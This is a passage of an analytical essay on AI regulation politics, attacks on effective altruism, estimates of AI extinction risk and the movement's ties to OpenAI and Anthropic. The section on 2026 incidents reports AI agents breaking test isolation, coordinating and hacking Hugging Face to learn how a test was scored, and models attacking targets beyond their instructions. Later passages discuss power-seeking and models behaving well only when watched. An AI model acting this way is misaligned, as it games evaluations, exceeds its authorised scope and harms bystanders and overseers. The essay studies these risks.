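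The accord didn't end the hostility. Stan (2026) reported on 5 October, in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, that Senator Moreno had accused Amodei of alarmism ahead of Anthropic's share sale. After Amodei published his proposals for binding rules on 30 November, Sacks wrote that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious" and contrasted Amodei's high-minded words with what his lobbyists were doing.

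The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and she suggests that hostility to AI grew after the attacks began. OpenAI's security incidents and the companies' own warnings could explain the increase just as well.

### What a delay would cost

Andreessen is right that delay can kill, which is why, in the earlier calculations, each year of waiting had to reduce extinction risk by a minimum amount to be justified. But he uses the word "murder" only for deaths caused by delay, and deaths caused by a company releasing a dangerous system too early matter just as much.

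A similar calculation applies to economic growth. Suppose AI would raise the world economy's growth from 3 to 4 per cent a year. A year's delay would then make output about 1 per cent lower in every later year (1.03 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 0.99). The world produces more than $100 trillion a year, so the loss would start at over $1 trillion annually. A 1 per cent chance of extinction also reduces expected future output by 1 per cent. Even someone who cares only about output should therefore accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. If AI would raise growth to 10 per cent, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than 6 points.

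People who think the risk is negligible will therefore oppose almost any delay, and their conclusion follows from that estimate. Forlini also reports fears that a slowdown would crash the stock market, which AI shares have pushed up. A crash would do real harm, but economies recover from crashes.

Competition is a weaker safeguard than accelerationists suppose. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that companies have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and points out that Meta delayed one of its products over safety concerns. These incentives work well when an unsafe product hurts its buyers, because they can go elsewhere. But markets are bad at preventing harm to people outside the sale, which is the usual economic argument for regulating pollution. Hugging Face, for example, was a bystander when OpenAI's agents broke into its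 systems during a test.

### Who gains from regulation

Regulation can help large companies. Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $100 billion, roughly the rate Anthropic was approaching in September 2026, would spend 0.02 per cent of it. A start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent and might give up.

This is why Anthropic points to the exemptions for smaller developers in the laws it has supported. SB 53, for example, applies most of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These exemptions address much of Sacks's objection, but they don't help a large company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Such a company can't take back a released model or make users keep its filters. Strict rules on safeguards would therefore favour companies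 like Anthropic, which keep their models closed. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) accuses Anthropic of casting suspicion on open-weight rivals for this reason.

Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode who had accused the company of falling short of its ideals. Mowshowitz reproduces both the reply and Calvin's charges. The table compares the losses Amodei claims, and the criticism that followed a leaked draft bill, with what Anthropic might have gained.

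| What Anthropic did | Possible gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supported SB 53 and other state laws | Rules close to its existing practice | Political risk when AI regulation was unpopular |
| Asked for government power to block releases | A hurdle for new rivals at the frontier | Intense criticism, and the government could block its own models |
| Supported limits on chip exports to China | Weaker Chinese competitors | Trouble with business partners it depends on |
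| Stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies | Less risk of rivals copying its models | Lost sales |
| Applied strict filters to biology requests | A reputation for safety | Frustrated scientists, whom rivals court with looser filters |
| Held its Mythos models back from general release from February to June 2026 | A reputation for safety | Much of a lead of several months |
| Drafted a federal bill overriding parts of state law | One set of rules, and a high bar for blocking its models | Criticism from safety advocates |

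Most of this fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic is scheming to profit from regulation. A company interested only in money would hardly have given up several months of sales or started a dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic lost a lot, although he suspects it had little choice in several cases.

The draft bill is the best evidence for Sacks's view. Calvin thought the bill would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to stop a dangerous model, and Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better. The bill suggests that the company's lobbyists sometimes pursue its interests at the expense of safety. But these critics thought the bill regulated Anthropic too weakly, so their objection supports tougher rules than the company wanted.

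Opponents of regulation have interests too. Axios noted in 2025 that Sacks and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles, which may benefit from light rules. Nvidia earns more when companies build AI faster. In July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier developer that had declined to sign an open letter to Washington led by Huang, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). This suggests that most of the biggest companies were not conspiring to get themselves regulated.

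### Would China win?

A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation warns that American companies will face delays and extra costs while China surges ahead with state money and no regard for the damage it might cause. Amodei shares part of this fear.

But China already has something like the queue that Sacks describes. Since August 2023, companies there have had to submit many public chatbots to the authorities for a security assessment before release. The assessments mostly cover political content, but they still take time, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models are only 6 to 12 months behind American ones. This gives little support to the claim that any pre-release review would make America lose the race.

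The Chinese government has also shown some interest in international rules. It signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warns that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, both governments said they would hold a dialogue on AI. None of this commits Chinese developers to slow down, and Chinese state media's hostility to Amodei's plan suggests that officials may see a slowdown as a way to hold China back. But the government has its own reasons to fear a system it can't control, and talks are the only way to find out what it would agree to.

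The administration's policy on chips doesn't fit its rhetoric well. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Sacks argues that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. He may be right, but they also give those companies more computing power, which is what they lack most. Someone who opposes safety tests because China might catch up should worry at least as much about these sales.

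### Attacks on the movement's character

Much of the campaign does not address policy questions, such as whether the government should test AI models before release. The *New York Post* called effective altruism a "wacky cult", according to Khaleej Times. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* discusses a 2015 article about killing lions to reduce animal suffering.

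A more serious moral disagreement lies behind the insults. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* argues that effective altruism could spread only after modern societies came to treat loyalty to family, religion and nation as unhealthy. Many people think they owe more to their children and fellow citizens than to strangers, and the movement gives these loyalties no weight in its calculations. The conflict is milder in practice, because an effective altruist can give a tenth of her income to strangers and spend the rest on her family.

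Caution about AI doesn't require impartiality, since a catastrophe would kill Americans too. In the earlier example, $1 billion cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Counting only the 340 million people in the United States, that saves 34,000 lives in expectation, at about $29,000 each. If the cut were 100 times smaller, each American life saved would cost about $2.9 million, still below the roughly $13 million the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a life when it decides whether a safety measure is worth paying for. An "America First" government that believed either estimate should therefore pay for the research.

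Peter Singer, whose 1972 argument inspired effective altruism, at first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he calls the memo a typical smear that dug up his most controversial views on unrelated subjects without showing that they had influenced the movement. He also corrects the claim that the movement neglects the living, pointing out that respondents to its 2024 survey would have spent most of its resources on reducing present suffering. The memo's line about shrimp and families is also inaccurate, since respondents gave people a larger share than animals. The memo is more accurate about foreigners, because effective altruists count everyone equally and money usually goes further in poor countries.

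Singer says he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. But he thinks controlling AI is now urgent even if extinction is unlikely. He fears that Trump is making the issue partisan, as he did with climate change, when any solution needs international cooperation. His position is a useful reply to the administration because he rejects the view it attributes to the whole movement but still wants caution.

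*The Economist* takes the movement's critics more seriously. Its leader, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, calls effective altruism "admirable, but dangerous". It credits effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress and says many critics would rather attack them than their arguments. But it also thinks people who claim to act for trillions of future people can talk themselves into ignoring the rights of those alive now. It worries most that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley believe only they can be trusted with AI.

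That fear is reasonable, and Carlsmith, who took a job at Anthropic, has expressed much the same fear about private companies. But it is a poor reason not to regulate those companies, because outside audits and a government power to block releases would limit what everyone inside them could do, including effective altruists.

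## How likely is a catastrophe?

Two people who share the same values will still disagree about almost every proposal for caution if one puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the other puts it at one in four. Specialists' estimates are even further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who thinks it is effectively zero.

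Some of the apparent disagreement arises because people are estimating different things. Existential catastrophe includes extinction as well as some outcomes that people would survive, so it must be at least as likely as extinction. "Catastrophe" alone can mean something much less severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if people carried on as usual. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion.

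### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave the movement's best-known estimate, about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, out of a total of one in six for all causes. He argues that humans control the fate of other species because of their mental abilities and could lose that position to machines with greater ones. *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces this argument from the book. In an interview, Ord broke the AI estimate down into a 50 per cent chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He also assumed that people would work hard to reduce the danger.

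Neither number comes from data. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that researchers have at least some relevant evidence and well-established models for asteroid impacts, and that Ord doesn't say precisely what he means by unaligned AI. The true risk can't be more than ten times Ord's figure, but it could be thousands of times smaller. That doesn't necessarily make his estimate too high, because it may already account for the chance that the risk is tiny. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent should estimate about 10 per cent.

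### Carlsmith's six claims

Open Philanthropy wanted something more detailed to justify its spending. Carlsmith's team there was investigating what colleagues summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls that his team wanted to publish reasoning that outsiders could check without having to trust the team, much as GiveWell does for malaria nets.

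The best-known work on this question is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries that such a system would have a reason to seek power whatever its goal was, because power helps with almost any goal. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is also hard to deal with, the system might actively resist people's efforts to contain it.

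He broke the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each one a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
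| Some systems in use seek power in such ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40 per cent figures reflect his main reasons for hope. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before anyone uses a system widely. People might also still recover after serious failures, since $1 trillion of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) is far short of the permanent defeat of humanity.

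In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10. His first two claims look much more likely than they did in 2021, now that companies sell agents that plan. Raising the probability of both to 95 per cent and keeping his other 2021 figures gives 8.9 per cent. Faster progress can therefore nearly double the original estimate, even if nobody becomes more pessimistic about alignment.

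### What goes wrong when people multiply

Carlsmith himself describes several problems with this method. One is that it is hard to judge a later claim as if the earlier ones had already come true. To judge his fifth claim, a reader has to imagine a world where AI systems have caused $1 trillion of damage despite warnings and efforts to prevent it. If she pictures today's world instead, she may say 40 per cent, when she would say 70 after living through those events. Changing that one figure from 40 to 70 would raise the total from 5.1 to 9 per cent.

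The answer can also depend on how many steps the argument has. Many people hesitate to assign any claim about the future a probability above 90 per cent. Six claims at 90 per cent each multiply to 53 per cent, and twelve to 28 per cent, so splitting the same argument into more steps can make its conclusion look less likely. Carlsmith tried a version with only three claims, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six-claim version.

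The product is also a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the claims were false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI to seize power.

Small errors also compound. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a fifth brings the overall probability to 13 per cent, and lowering each by a fifth brings it to under 2 per cent. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent. A single overall guess would be no more reliable, though, and would hide the reasoning. The six numbers are most useful for finding out where two people disagree. If a sceptic accepts that agents will be powerful and profitable but thinks they will be easy to control, the argument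 should be about the third claim.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Its announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 specialists in existential risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

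Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams, over four stages. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because nobody would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers scored answers to questions about the distant future partly on how well participants predicted each other's answers. This gives participants a reason to think carefully about what others believe, which may differ from what is true.

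The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, their estimates were 12 and 2.1 per cent respectively. Neither group changed its estimates much after months of debate. The risk isn't negligible even on the superforecasters' estimate, since a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today.

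Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent and found the results awkward. In *The Extinction Tournament*, he noted that Ord's total for all causes, one in six, was about 16 times the superforecasters' and 2.5 times the specialists'. But Ord's figure also covers existential catastrophes that people survive, so the real gap is smaller.

The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. But the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would have extremely bad effects on humanity within the next 1,000 years, compared with 40 per cent for the worried group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when powerful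 AI would arrive, so the forecasts of AI progress since then are especially relevant.

### What AI researchers think

Katja Grace, who published an essay on slowing down AI in 2022, has led four surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts. The third and best documented, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had recently published at six leading venues. It asked different random groups how likely each of the following was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

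| Possible cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent because the last row is higher than the first, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

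Wording affected the answers about timing even more. Researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave even odds by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

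About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, says that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 per cent, with a mean of 18.3. Grace's team invited 19,874 researchers, about 10 per cent of whom replied, and analysed 1,580 responses. The survey probably under-represented staff at frontier developers, because these companies now publish less at the venues where the team found researchers' names.

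Because so few people replied, critics reasonably wonder whether worried people were more likely to answer. A later version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, although nobody can measure the worries of people who didn't reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much a sample can matter. People attending a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question. Similarly, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

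Researchers who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher estimates in 2023. Many machine learning experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, so perhaps learning about the arguments makes people worry. Or perhaps people who already worry are more likely to study the arguments. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project surveys a panel of 339 experts in computer science, economics, policy and the AI industry roughly every month. The Institute originally presented one result as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. Commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the experts had actually predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would later say a rapid scenario best matched events, and the Institute corrected its report. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most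 of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the likely date if so. The Institute's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. These forecasts don't address whether AGI will be dangerous.

Prominent individuals have given much higher figures. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Their experience is valuable, but journalists are more likely to report a shocking figure than a low one. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added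 that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

### Whose forecasts of progress came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

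| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

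Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but specialists did so by less. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and no individual in either group beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Green hydrogen turned out to cost more than either group predicted, and the specialists' predictions were further off. People who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, which would explain why specialists were more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

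The most accurate forecasters on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. The results therefore count against sceptics who were calm mainly because they expected AI to advance slowly, but they provide little evidence on whether powerful AI would be dangerous.

AI researchers' forecasts have also kept moving earlier. The year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If the forecasts had been unbiased, new information should have moved that year later about as often as earlier.

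People close to the movement predicted the speed of AI progress somewhat better, though not well. In early 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would probably arrive around 2050, and two years later she moved the date to 2040. Those who worried about AI early on were worse at predicting what it would look like. The Singularity Institute's case, as Karnofsky described it in 2012, concerned a machine that maximised a numerical goal. Today's leading systems learned from human writing and usually understand what people mean, so some of the original arguments need new support before anyone applies them to these systems.

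### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society greatly, but reject treating it like "a separate species". Their thesis is a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

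The prediction depends on the difference between inventing something and using it. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start using those products, and organisations slowly change how they work to benefit from them. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan emphasises that there is a "big gap between models and products" and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. On this view, rapidly rising test scores don't mean that society will change equally fast, and people will have time to notice problems and respond.

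Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control powerful AI with familiar methods, such as monitoring, limits on access and systems that fail safely. They want governments to concentrate on making society more resilient to attacks and accidents, whatever the cause. They worry that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for instance by giving a few companies or officials control of it.

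In an earlier essay, they argued that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction at all. Like Loi and colleagues, they regard such figures as little more than opinions, because nobody has past cases or a tested theory to calculate them from. That is a good reason not to use them in precise calculations, but a government still has to judge roughly how large the danger is, since doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is small enough.

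*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Steam engines also spread gradually, but they could not design better steam engines. If AI does most AI research, past rates of adoption may be a poor guide to how quickly its effects will arrive, because a developer can use its own systems without waiting for hospitals or law firms to buy them.

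### The incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how powerful agents behave when things go wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) treats the attack as an example of AI doing something dangerous or illegal to achieve a goal people had set.

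That is close to what Carlsmith's argument predicts. He claimed only that access and influence would be useful for many goals, not that AI would hate people or want power for its own sake. Here the goal was just a test score. The attack also shows that agents can cooperate in ways their developer didn't intend. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

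Anthropic also had this problem. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations since April during badly configured tests. Britain's AI Security Institute then tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model. Two models are too few to establish that more capable models do this more often.

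This evidence is much stronger for unwanted behaviour than for extinction. The break-ins happened during tests, and hacking tests reward skills and strategies that most work doesn't. OpenAI contained its agents once it knew what they were doing. The agents caused far less than $1 trillion of damage, and METR's account gives no sign of a lasting plan to gain power over people. To disempower humanity, AI systems would have to keep their computing power and money, get hold of factories or human workers, and withstand a determined effort to stop them. Carlsmith lists such obstacles himself and thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures.

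The attack also weakens part of the case for AI as normal technology. Agents harmed Hugging Face while a developer was still testing them, so slow adoption by customers did not protect it. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that better isolation and monitoring, both ordinary security measures, might have prevented the attack.

How much such an incident should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on her initial estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that current methods of controlling AI will fail disastrously on more powerful systems, and that the attack was twice as likely to happen if they will fail as if they won't. She should then raise her estimate to about 18 per cent. Someone who started at 1 per cent and interpreted the attack the same way should go up to about 2 per cent. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but their estimates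 still differ by a factor of about nine.

Some researchers became more worried. Christiano wrote in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted frontier development to slow down or stop (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In Grace's 2023 survey, only 35 per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. The two surveys used different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

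### What should change people's minds

Sceptics should become more worried if unrequested attacks grow more common from one generation of models to the next even though developers train against them. If an agent outside a test kept running after its developer tried to shut it down, that would be even stronger evidence, because the sceptical case relies on people being able to correct mistakes. Tens of billions of dollars of damage from agents in ordinary use would also be stronger evidence, because although well short of Carlsmith's $1 trillion, it would show that markets and regulators had failed to stop a serious problem while it was small.

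People who expect a catastrophe should become less worried if independent evaluators find that unwanted behaviour becomes rarer as models become more capable. This evidence would be more convincing if developers could also usually predict how a new model would behave in unfamiliar situations, because they would then have some of the understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares say they lack. Several years in which millions of capable agents did ordinary work and caused only local accidents should also reduce worry. So should quick and effective responses to those accidents, because Carlsmith's fourth and fifth claims both assume that people fail to correct the problem in time.

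Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret, because a model that knows it is being tested could behave well only while people are checking. One precondition for the danger in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Evaluators therefore need to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, and interpretability researchers need ways to detect deception by examining the model's internals. If such evidence is missing, a period without incidents should still reassure people, but less. Anyone who expects AI to behave well until it takes over has to explain what they would expect to see if it were safe.

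## Has taking part made AI safer or only faster?

The break-ins of 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that people close to effective altruism had tried hard to influence. Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017, and several people with ties to the movement founded Anthropic in 2021. Supporters of this strategy think it made both companies safer, while critics think it helped start the race that everyone involved said they feared.

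### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In early 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit little more than a year old, and it had asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant of $30 million over three years for general costs, under which Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would pay for. Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research and careful analysis of future policy problems.

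Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy thought that if it arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but it also gave OpenAI far more money than it gave those groups. That October it recommended $3.75 million over three years for Yudkowsky's institute, an eighth of the OpenAI grant (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). According to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement more than the money.

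People still argue about whether the grant helped OpenAI build powerful AI sooner. One commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reviewed correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky, was sure that OpenAI would have existed without the grant. The commenter thought the most likely difference was that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019.

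Another participant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with perhaps a 1 per cent chance that any one is an extremely impressive model. At that rate, $30 million buys a 26 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰). If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, another 30 would raise its chance from 63 to 73 per cent. If it could already afford 1,000, the extra 30 would make almost no difference. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The $30 million grant was roughly a fifth of those donations, which is enough to have mattered.

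Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, part of which appears in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. In hindsight, he considered the grant one of Open Philanthropy's better ones, partly because it gave him a say in OpenAI's early decisions.

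Open Philanthropy had planned to renew the grant only if OpenAI was significantly helping to reduce risk, or if the partnership was tangibly helping it do so. The commenter who defended the grant described Karnofsky as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" but named no decision that he had changed, and pointed out that a director's influence is hard to demonstrate. While he was on the board, OpenAI published its charter, which included a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success. The promise may reflect his influence, but OpenAI has never acted on it.

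### The founding of Anthropic

Karnofsky was still a director when some of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff decided to leave. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, resigned at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and others. He has said the group believed that more computing power would keep improving models but wouldn't make them safe. He denies that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and says it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when you can carry out your own.

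Their departure counts against the case for influencing a lab from within, at least at OpenAI. Amodei ran its research and a sympathetic funder had a seat on the board, but the group concluded that it could do more good elsewhere. Their departure also left fewer people at OpenAI to argue for caution. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that September.

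At first Anthropic tried not to add to the race. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI started the boom that November by releasing ChatGPT, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom by a few months at most, and the company lost the chance to be first. By 2026 it no longer held back in this way. On 5 June it called for a coordinated slowdown, and four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web.

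### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruism. Four of the six directors had voted to dismiss him, and two of those four had ties to the movement. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, which also funded her research centre at Georgetown University. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was on the board of the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, were not known as effective altruists.

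Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman on their own. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against one another. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after the dismissal, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

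OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the board's dismissal of Altman. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of their findings, in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances had not led to the dismissal. In their view, the board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not require it.

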